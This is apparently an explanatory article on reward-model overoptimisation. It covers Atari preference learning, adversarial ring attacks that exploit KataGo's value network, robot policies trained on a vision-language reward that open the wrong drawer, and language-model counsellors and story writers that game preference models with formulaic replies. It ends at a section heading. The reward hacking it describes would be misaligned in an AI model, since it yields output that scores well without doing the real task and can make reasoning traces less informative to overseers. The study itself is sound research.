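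To test whether this mattered, the researchers also trained a version using only comparisons from the beginning of training. A program labelled each comparison by preferring the clip that earned more points in the game, so the labels contained no mistakes. The early-only version had 5,000 comparisons, nearly as many as the ordinary version's 5,500.

The early-only version did poorly. In Pong, where two players bat a ball back and forth, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored any, so the same rally went on indefinitely. An untrained player loses almost every point, so the early clips presumably showed many points lost and hardly any won. The preference model had learned to penalise losing points but not to reward scoring them, and the agent optimised only for avoiding losses.

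A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze preference models that had already worked. Their experiments used nine games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The agent first imitated recorded human play, then trained for 50 million steps on the preference model's rewards. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest during training. The preference model learned from the new comparisons every 100,000 steps. In most runs, the labeller was again a program.

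For each game, Ibarz and colleagues then took the finished preference model from the best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch, with no further comparisons. Although the model had already learned from all 6,800 comparisons when the new agent began training, the agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained with fresh comparisons, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

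The comparisons in the original run covered the loopholes the original agent had found. A new agent could find others, and nobody was labelling its play. Ibarz and colleagues also noticed that the predicted rewards matched the game's rewards better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and that an agent could exploit this imprecise timing. For instance, if a model rewards approaching a treasure as well as capturing it, an agent might earn more by approaching it repeatedly.

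When the researchers used fresh comparisons, the game score fell while the predicted reward rose, but only temporarily. Once an exploit became a noticeable part of the agent's play, it appeared in the clips and the labels counted against it.

Even with fresh comparisons, the preference model was not equivalent to the game's own score. The table compares agents trained with fresh comparisons from the program with agents that used the same learning algorithm but saw the real score.

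| Game | Trained on the preference model | Trained on the game score |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The comparison is unequal because the labels covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's play, while the real score covered all of it. Part of the gap also arises because the labels record which of two clips is better but not by how much. In Seaquest, the player's submarine earns many points for bringing divers to the surface and few for shooting enemies, but the agent never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels not showing how much more one clip was worth than another, and partly to their own change to the game,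 which left only a small penalty for running out of air.

### How a Go program corrects its scorer

In a Go program, the scorer is a value network, which takes a board position and estimates the chance of winning from it. The same network usually also suggests moves. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, ran 1,600 simulations before each move, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Each simulation has four stages:

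1. Start from the current position and follow the tree of moves examined so far, favouring moves with a high average value and moves that the network suggests but the search has rarely tried.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Ask the network for that position's value and its suggested moves.
4. Pass the value back along the path and update the average of every move on it.

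Researchers call each simulation a visit. Because the search averages many values, a single mistake does limited harm. Suppose the network gives a position a 90 per cent chance of winning when the real chance is 20 per cent. If the next nine visits go to later positions and return the correct 20 per cent, the average drops to 27 per cent. Averaging does not help if the network makes the same mistake about all the later positions.

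More search also makes the program's evaluations more accurate, because some branches reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the winner. This is a large part of the answer to the objection, since drawing more samples in best-of-n adds no such check. The same preference model scores every sample, and nothing else determines their quality.

The other part of the answer is that the program trains on games against itself. The final result of each game becomes the value target for every position in it, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes for AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. If the network overrates some kind of position, the search steers towards it, the program loses, and those positions enter the training data as losses. This corrects the error as long as the program's own play reaches those positions and its opponent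 can exploit the mistake.

Self-play does not always meet those conditions. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested AlphaZero-style programs on two games for which the best moves are known exactly. One was Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular bar and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. The trained programs still played both games far from perfectly, even though every result they learned from was correct.

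### The rings that KataGo misjudges

KataGo is a strong open-source Go program trained in the same way. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

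A player captures a connected group of stones in Go by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounding and capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99 per cent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

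| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the last two win rates come from too few games to distinguish them. At 4,096 visits, KataGo already plays far better than any human professional. More search probably helps so little because the network evaluates the ring wrongly at every stage before the capture, so averaging over later positions doesn't correct the error until a branch reaches the capture.

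The weakness is also simple enough for people to exploit. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer.

KataGo's developer offered an explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about the later experiments. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network has too little data to learn them, and what it learns from ordinary fights between large groups does not carry over well enough. Self-play also uses one network for both players. When one side builds a vulnerable ring, the other side also undervalues the attack, so the game seldom produces the loss that would correct the error.

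An opponent found these positions by optimising against a frozen copy of KataGo. KataGo's own search did not find them, so the result is not evidence that search makes a Go program worse. It does show that a scorer can remain badly wrong about positions its own search rarely reaches, even after learning from millions of correct results. A policy trained against a frozen preference model is in much the same situation as the opponent, because it can also keep searching until it finds something the fixed network overrates.

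### Three attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions with a ring. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it started winning again using a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues and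 the 27 per cent figure from *Beyond the Board*.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
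| After nine rounds | Ring, last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence worked against the attacks it had trained on. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of KataGo soon beat the previous attacker more than 95 per cent of the time at 256 visits. But a new attacker could still find another ring that worked, even if it differed from earlier ones only in size or in the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a human player. The newly trained attacker in the table was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation spent on the defended program, although its attack almost stopped working when that program used 4,096 visits.

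The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause of the weakness. It is weaker evidence about strong players, because Tseng and colleagues estimate that their transformer needed 32,768 visits to reach top human level, while KataGo is superhuman with 64. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* proposes a network that combines convolution with a transformer, partly to handle ring patterns. Tseng and colleagues cite a test by Wu and co-workers in which a hybrid of this kind was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

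The "gift" attack exploits a different error. KataGo gives up two stones, expecting to recapture, but the rule against repeating an earlier board forbids the recapture. According to KataGo's developer, the network's estimates in these positions do not change when the rule changes, probably because the rule almost never matters in ordinary games. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than it does a misjudged ring.

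These win rates may not apply to current versions of KataGo, because its training site lists new, stronger networks from March and April 2026. But the nine-round experiment suggests why a complete repair is hard. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so examples that exposed an error were scarce. Once the program had them, the games' final results were enough to correct it.

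### Planners that overrate unfamiliar actions

Planners for simulated robots have a similar but milder problem. TD-MPC, a widely used family of planners, uses a dynamics model to predict the results of a short sequence of actions, then adds a value network's estimate of what would follow. It carries out the first action and plans again. The simulator supplies true rewards for the actions the robot actually takes.

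*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) reports that the value networks in these planners persistently overestimate, and attributes this to a mismatch in how actions are chosen. The planner chooses the actions that the robot carries out and that enter the training data. But the value network's training targets are computed as if a separate learned policy will choose the next action, and that policy tends to choose actions the value network rates highly. If the planner rarely takes those actions, their estimated values are extrapolations that aren't checked against real rewards.

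The error can then grow, because each value estimate includes the estimate for the next step. Suppose this choice adds 0.01 of false value at every step and each step counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before. The overestimate settles at 0.99 × 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 0.99, about a hundred times the error at a single step. *TD-M(PC)²* shows that the planner amplifies such errors further. It addresses this by keeping the learned policy close to the actions in the training data, which resembles the KL penalty in RLHF.

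Value estimates can also be too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) measured the value estimates of TD-MPC2, a later planner in the family, after training it without planning. The estimates were far too low and almost the same for every episode, apparently because training had never reached the actions that lead to high returns. Training with a planner that tries many random action sequences partly corrected such errors.

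The two findings are compatible. A planner exploits the value network's errors when it picks the action with the highest estimate, but the robot then carries out that action and the simulator returns a real reward. Overestimates that lead the planner to choose an action are therefore easier to correct than underestimates, which lead it to avoid the actions that would reveal the error. Random exploration helps correct underestimates.

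### How well people can supply the correction

Correction works only if the feedback is accurate, covers the states that the search now reaches, and arrives before the search has moved far beyond them. A game or a simulator can provide such feedback automatically, at least for the states that its players or robots visit. KataGo's current training run has used 93.4 million games, and the rules determined the result of each one. A person needs longer than four seconds to judge a game of Go, but even at four seconds each, judging that many games would take almost twelve years of unbroken work.

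Christiano and colleagues could get a human comparison in three to five seconds because the clips were short. For longer clips, they found that the time needed grew roughly in proportion to the length. A plan whose effects take months to appear would take far longer to judge. People could judge a prediction of its effects instead, but then errors in the prediction would carry over into the labels.

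The delay between labels matters even in Atari. When Ibarz and colleagues used human labellers, new labels arrived about every six hours. In between, the agent took around 1.2 million steps while training on a preference model that had no labels for its latest behaviour. Six hours was evidently short enough to prevent lasting exploitation in these games, but a faster learner or a stronger search could exploit the model more in the same time.

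Human labels were also less accurate than the program's. People made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons, which did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Some labels reflected a different goal from the game's. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeller marked down clips in which the player died, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. More labels from the same person would have reinforced these errors.

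Developers of language models can also collect new comparisons when they find that a policy is exploiting its preference model. This works between rounds of training, when they have time to inspect the policy's outputs. It cannot correct a search that runs once, such as best-of-n on a user's question, because the search picks its answer before anyone can compare the candidates.

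## Robots trained on a visual reward: success and failure rise together

New comparisons can repair a preference model only if someone notices that a policy is exploiting it. In most of the experiments so far, the sign was a fall in the true score. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies whose success rate rose during training, but the robots also performed the right action on the wrong object more often.

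In the main task, a simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The arm runs on a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a short sequence of movements. A run consists of 75 such sequences and has one of three outcomes:

- *Success*: the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open.
- *Wrong-object failure*: the task fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further.
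- *Other failure*: everything else, mostly runs that make little progress.

The outcome is judged from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, but the reward model's only inputs are eight camera frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer".

The main reward model is Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which was built from a vision-language model, one that takes both images and text, and trained on more than a million recordings of robots and people. Part of the training uses comparisons, as in other preference models, but the comparisons come from the data rather than from people's choices. For example, an expert demonstration counts as better than a failed attempt, and a recording of the instructed task counts as better than one of a different task. Robometer also learns to predict progress and success from a single recording. Luo and colleagues used its predicted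 probability of success at the last frame as the proxy score.

They trained the policy with PPO for 5,040 runs, then tested it on 512 fixed random seeds. As a control, they trained the same policy on true completion, which is the middle drawer's final opening distance divided by 54 mm, capped at 1.

### Better at opening drawers, no better at choosing one

Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of runs and had wrong-object failures in 14.1 per cent. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The last column counts every run that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm, including successes.

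| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failure | Upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer, published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The 95 per cent intervals are roughly ±3 to 5 points. All five training runs on Robometer raised both rates. After three more runs for each reward, bringing the total to eight each, the wrong-object failure rate was 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with true completion.

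Among runs that ended in success or a wrong-object failure, successes made up 55 per cent before training, 52 per cent after training on Robometer, and 66 per cent after training on true completion. Training on Robometer's scores made the policy open drawers more often but gave it almost no incentive to choose the middle one.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, RoboReward-8B, to rate a recording's progress from 1 to 5. The third row of the table follows Liang and colleagues' published method for training robots with Robometer. That method adds up the predicted progress at every step and ends the run once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. On drawer runs from a related experiment, the prediction passed this threshold in 89 per cent of wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of successes.

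Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second starting policy on a different cabinet layout. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. They used the same seeds before and after training, so they could trace how each run's outcome changed. Most of the new successes and wrong-object failures replaced other failures, in which the policy had achieved little. Over 2,560 pairs of runs, 302 of these other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

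Policies trained on Robometer moved about as far from the first starting policy as those trained on true completion (2.46 and 2.33 nats per decision), so a difference in KL divergence doesn't explain the result. Limiting the divergence would have reduced the rise in wrong-object failures, but also the gain in success. From the second starting policy, wrong-object failures were up by 0.7 points at 0.46 nats, 2.0 at 1.01 and 3.8 at 2.15, and success rose alongside them.

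The effect also appeared on a physical arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one and no further training. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3 per cent of 120 trials to 24.2 per cent with the Robometer policies and 10.0 per cent with the true-completion policies, a gap of 14.2 points (interval about 4 to 25). Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with the Robometer policies and 20.0 per cent with the true-completion policies, although 120 trials are too few to establish that the Robometer increase was real.

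### How an accurate scorer hides the problem

Robometer passed two checks that developers commonly make before they trust a reward model. It separated successes from failures, and the success rate rose during training.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the usual measure of how well scores separate successes from failures. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 runs, but only 0.539, barely better than chance, when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

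The two figures fit together because the overall AUROC is a weighted average. Let λ be the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. Then

AUROC(all failures) = λ · AUROC(wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(other failures)

With 17.2 per cent successes and 14.1 per cent wrong-object failures, other failures make up the remaining 68.7 per cent of runs. So λ = 14.1/(14.1 + 68.7) = 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against other failures was 0.914, which gives

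0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85

Most of the overall AUROC comes from Robometer scoring successful runs above runs in which very little happened. Even if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The results for the second starting policy and the policies trained from it were close to this. Their overall AUROC was 0.813, but the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.372, so a wrong-object failure usually scored higher than a success. In 13 of the 16 highest-scoring runs, the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

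Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer used the word "middle" by rescoring the same frames with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score for every outcome fell below 0.02, so the model did distinguish opening a drawer from other tasks. With "open the top drawer", the average for runs that had opened the middle drawer should have fallen, but it rose from 0.68 to 0.75, while the average for runs that had opened the upper drawer stayed near 0.60. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin.

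This is surprising at first, because both reward models had trained on recordings paired with the wrong instruction. But Robometer's pairs came from a huge and varied collection, and presumably few differed only in which of two similar objects the robot handled. The model could therefore learn from most of them without learning to tell one drawer from another.

Lee and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's held-out accuracy and the success rate of the policies trained on it, across three simulated tasks, and called held-out accuracy an effective signal of how training would turn out. In language models, it had already proved a poor guide to training results. The drawer experiment shows a different weakness. Success rose, as a good accuracy figure would suggest, but some failures also became more common, and even a perfect correlation between accuracy and success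 would not show which ones.

### Why both outcomes become more common

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the base probability of each run by exp(r/β), where r is the run's proxy score. Luo and colleagues added up these probabilities for each type of outcome. If p₀(c) is the share of the base policy's runs that have outcome c, the new share is

p(c) = p₀(c) · M(c)/M

M(c) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's runs with outcome c, and M is the same average over all its runs. An outcome becomes more common exactly when M(c) is larger than M.

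When β is large, so that optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β. The new share is then approximately

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (mean score of outcome c − mean score of all runs)/β]

So under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the overall mean, even if another outcome scores higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the same condition for flattery in language models.

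For the first starting policy, Robometer's mean scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all runs, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. At β = 10, the share of successes grows by a factor of 1 + 0.32/10, from 17.2 to about 17.7 per cent, and the share of wrong-object failures grows by a factor of 1 + 0.29/10, from 14.1 to about 14.5 per cent. The share of other failures falls by the same total amount. Both outcomes grow at nearly the same rate because their mean scores differ by only 0.03, while both are about 0.3 above the mean for all runs.

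If every run with a given outcome received exactly that outcome's mean score, this small difference would eventually make wrong-object failures less common as optimisation continued. They would start to decline once the overall mean passed 0.61, by which point they would make up 37 per cent of runs, with successes at 59 per cent and other failures at 4 per cent. But real scores vary within each outcome, and under strong optimisation the highest scores matter more than the means.

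The formula describes an ideal optimum over behaviour the base policy already has, but training also creates new behaviour. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's runs to match the increase in proxy score that training achieved. This gave rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the measured rises over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For true completion, the reweighting gave changes of 14.3 and −2.5, while the measured changes were 14.5 and 1.9. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of a large change than to the size of a small one.

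### Predicting which cube a robot will stack

The rule uses only runs from the policy before training, so it can be tested in advance. Luo and colleagues did this with a second simulated task, in which the robot must place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, sits beside it. Half the demonstrations used to train the starting policy stacked the decoy, and the policy had largely learned to choose a cube by its position, so if the cubes swap places, it mostly stacks the other one.

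A policy that chooses by position can stack more decoys mainly by stacking fewer targets. The score of a wrong-object stack should therefore be compared with the score of a correct stack, and no longer with the average over all runs.

The researchers made a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on it. The table shows Robometer's mean scores before training and the share of wrong-object stacks before and after.

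| Arrangement | Score, wrong-object stacks | Score, correct stacks | Score, all runs | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | more | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, both decoy colours | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.30 | no increase | 18% → 0% |

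All three predictions were right. When the decoy was near-red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from the second position, whichever cube the robot had used, so training favoured whichever cube stood there. In the last arrangement, the same position preference had to apply to both decoys. Stacks of the blue decoy scored so low that the first position, which held the target, scored higher overall. Training on true success instead of Robometer's scores removed the wrong-object stacks in every arrangement.

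The success in the second and third rows is also evidence that Robometer can correct a policy's choice of object. Liang and colleagues had seen this on a real robot, where training with Robometer raised success from 20 to 85 per cent and taught the policy to avoid moving the wrong object. They also found that RoboReward reinforced the mistake by giving top scores for picking up the wrong object.

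The table also shows that the hardest part of applying the rule is choosing the right comparison. In all three arrangements, wrong-object stacks scored above the average run, so someone using the drawer comparison would have predicted an increase every time and been wrong twice. Luo and colleagues knew which comparison to use because they had studied how the starting policy responded when the cubes changed places. With a less predictable policy, it may be hard to tell which runs an outcome competes with.

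They recommend using the rule as a check before any training, by running the starting policy, labelling the outcomes, scoring the runs and comparing the mean scores for each outcome. This takes 120 to 512 runs, few enough for a person to label from video, whereas training once takes 5,040. The check predicted the right direction in all nine combinations of policy, task and reward they tried. They made seven of the nine predictions before training, but the two made afterwards include the main Robometer result on the drawer. Four of the nine combinations also share one starting policy, so the results are weaker evidence than nine independent successes would be.

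### Scoring a run with the other objects put back

A wrong-object failure scores highly because the robot moves something the instruction doesn't mention. Luo and colleagues propose removing that movement from the frames. After each run, they restore the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, return every unnamed object to its starting position, render the frames again, and score them with the same Robometer and instruction. The robot and the named object stay where they were in the original frames. If the arm has opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer as it was at the start.

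On the drawer policy's runs, this cut the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean score of successes barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new score raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, nearly the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had done serious harm, wrong-object stacks fell from 26 of 128 runs to none, and correct stacks rose from 24 to between 102 and 106. On the physical arm, wrong-object failures occurred in 10.8 per cent of trials with the repaired policies and 24.2 per cent with the ordinary Robometer policies.

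Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. Other simple repairs failed:

- Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm lowered drawer successes from 88 to 25 of 512, because 85 of the original 88 successes had nudged another drawer that far.
- Subtracting the score under "open the top drawer" from the score under the real instruction made wrong-object failures rank above successes, since the first of those scores was higher for the runs that had opened the middle drawer.

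Luo and colleagues describe the re-rendered reward as needing no labels, and it is true that nobody marks runs as successes or failures. But it does need a simulator that can restore every object's position at every scored frame, and a correct list of the objects the instruction names. That list supplies the information Robometer had failed to use. A simulator with this much information could often measure success directly, as it did here for the control. The repair is most useful where connecting words to objects is easy but writing a success test for each task is hard.

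It also assumes that unnamed objects are irrelevant to the task. A robot told to fetch a book may have to move a cup first, but the re-rendered frames would still show the cup in the way. If the robot knocked the cup off the table, the frames given to the reward model would not show the accident. Even after the repair, the share of runs that opened the upper drawer rose by 4.7 points, about the same as under true completion, because neither reward penalises that movement.

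Where outcome labels are available, a small classifier can do much the same job. For the second drawer policy, Luo and colleagues trained one on 384 runs labelled by the simulator. It gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for all runs. When they trained the policy on Robometer's score multiplied by the classifier's score, success rose by 15.5 points and wrong-object failures stayed about the same.

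### Rising success and the familiar fall

Measured by success rate, the drawer policy never showed the fall in true score that marks overoptimisation. But a success rate treats opening the wrong drawer and doing nothing as equally bad, which is part of why the failure is hard to notice. Suppose instead that opening the wrong drawer counts as a harm, so the true score is +1 for a success, −1 for a wrong-object failure and 0 otherwise. In simulation, the average starts at 0.03 and is about 0.02 after training on Robometer, compared with 0.15 after training on true completion. On the physical arm, it goes from 0.03 to −0.07 with Robometer and to 0.10 with true completion. The extra successes from Robometer therefore brought no net gain in simulation and a net loss on the real cabinet.

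A more restricted version of the experiment produced the familiar fall in success. Luo and colleagues kept the diffusion policy fixed and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 noise sequences to start from. In one run on the drawer task, Robometer's mean score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. A selector trained on true completion reached 54 successes, so good sequences were available.

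Both patterns follow from M(c)/M. Under weak optimisation, the mean score of each type of outcome determines whether it becomes more common, so successes and wrong-object failures both increase while runs that achieve little decrease. Under strong optimisation, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores. If wrong-object failures have those scores, they displace successes too. Across 26 settings of the restricted experiment, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89, although the researchers set β using the score increase measured after training.

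Other robot experiments have produced high proxy scores with little or no success at any stage. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) used a general vision-language model to judge a simulated nut-assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the model often predicted success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng et al., 2026) trained robots that began with random movements. When GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the reward, most failures combined high predicted success with low true success.

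The starting policy may explain much of the contrast. A robot that moves at random almost never completes a task, so training has hardly any true successes to reinforce and many ways to find false ones. The drawer policy already succeeded in about one run in six, which gave training true successes to reinforce. Training also reinforced errors, but the rising success rate hid them.

### Other tasks and other judges

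The main evidence comes from two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and from one physical cabinet. Each policy could do only its own task. Optimisation was also modest, since the Robometer policies succeeded in only about 27 per cent of drawer runs. The experiments don't show whether more training would have kept success and failure rising together or led to the familiar fall in success.

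General-purpose policies make similar mistakes before any such training. *InstructMove* (2026) examined failures of π0.5, a policy that follows instructions across many tasks, and found that in most of them the robot lifted the wrong object. In 15 of 18 cases, that object shared an obvious feature with the right one, such as its colour or shape. Training on a reward model that scored these lifts above the average run would probably make them more common, but nobody has yet tested this with the controls used in the drawer experiment.

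Choosing the wrong object may also be an unusually easy mistake for other judges to detect. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language judges on 2,197 recorded attempts at robot tasks. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, while RoboReward-8B reached 0.62. The judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but little better than chance when it depended on whether parts had made contact. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depended on contact.

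A better judge might therefore have caught the wrong drawer and still overrated a peg that stopped just short of its hole. The rule applies to that failure too, because it depends only on scores. But someone has to think of the failure and label it separately before the check can be used. If Luo and colleagues had labelled the drawer runs only as successes and failures, the low scores of the many unproductive runs would have pulled the failures' average well below the overall mean, and the check would not have detected the problem.

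## Conversations: training a counsellor, a story writer and a public chatbot

In the drawer experiment, a simulator recorded which drawer had moved. A counselling session or a short story has no such record, so developers who train language models on these tasks often still rely on a preference model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues did this with a recent model on both tasks in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), and found the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022.

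The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. For counselling, it read part of a conversation and wrote the counsellor's next reply. A preference model then scored the reply, having been trained on about 30,000 comparisons drawn from clinical psychologists' annotations. For fiction, the policy wrote a short story from a prompt, and the scorer was a public preference model trained on people's choices between stories. At each of 200 training steps, the policy wrote 16 outputs for each of 32 prompts. Training made an output more likely if it scored above the average for its prompt, and less likely if it scored below.

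Two outside benchmarks supplied the true scores. In MindEval, one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a language model grades 96 stories on 22 criteria to produce a score out of 100.

The proxy scores climbed throughout training, but the benchmark scores did not. The counselling policy peaked at 3.69 on MindEval and scored 3.37 at step 200, while the fiction policy peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. The table shows where the counselling policy's scores dropped.

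| MindEval criterion | Best checkpoint | Average over steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 |
| Relationship with the patient | 3.76 | 3.51 |
| Natural communication | 3.29 | 2.52 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 |

Half of the overall loss came from natural communication, the criterion that covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Scores on the other four criteria also fell, so the policy had become slightly worse at counselling as well as more repetitive.

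### "Okay" and "galactic"

By the end of training, about 60 per cent of the counselling replies began with "Okay", compared with almost none at the start. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, and a single story about a galactic empire may be good. The problem is repetition across outputs, which the preference model can't penalise because it scores one output at a time. This would be true even if it scored each story accurately. If space operas score slightly higher than other stories, strong optimisation favours them every time, because the hundredth scores as high as the first.

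Other habits made individual replies worse. In one test conversation, a patient mentioned meeting his wife after her dental appointment and having ice cream with her. The policy responded as if this were how the couple had first met. Its reply included a question about what she was like on that first date, then an offer to talk about his family or something else instead. Replies at this stage tended to restate what the patient had just said, interpret it, and include several questions at once. Baldo and colleagues checked them against a list of 20 such habits. More than 90 per cent of replies had at least one, and the average reply had more than four, nearly three times as many as at the start of training.

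The habits also appeared in the policy's reasoning, the text it writes before answering, which the preference model doesn't score. In the fiction task, the share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the Reddit forum the prompts came from, rose from 1 to 59 per cent. The policy's answer depends on its reasoning, so training that rewards the answer can also reinforce the reasoning that preceded it. Developers read reasoning traces to check what a model is doing, and they may learn less from traces that have become formulaic.

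### Letting the scorer read the earlier replies

If the preference model's input included the previous three replies, and they had also begun with "Okay", it might give the fourth a lower score. Baldo and colleagues tested this by training the counsellor on longer exchanges. Each run started from a conversation in the dataset, and the policy wrote up to four replies, with another language model answering as the patient in between. The preference model scored each reply based on the whole conversation up to that point, and the average of these scores was the reward for every reply in the run.

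MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Among other habits, the policy again stacked questions and offered the patient a choice of answers. In these longer exchanges, it also recited details the patient had already given and closed with stock questions about whether there was anything else to discuss.

Access to the earlier replies helps only if the preference model has learned to judge repetition. The counsellors in its training data presumably seldom repeated themselves the way an optimised policy does, so a history full of "Okay" was another unfamiliar input. An average of four scores also measures whether each reply looks good when it appears, not whether the patient was better off at the end. A longer conversation therefore gave the policy more replies to optimise without giving the scorer any new evidence about the outcome.

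### Retraining on the known exploits

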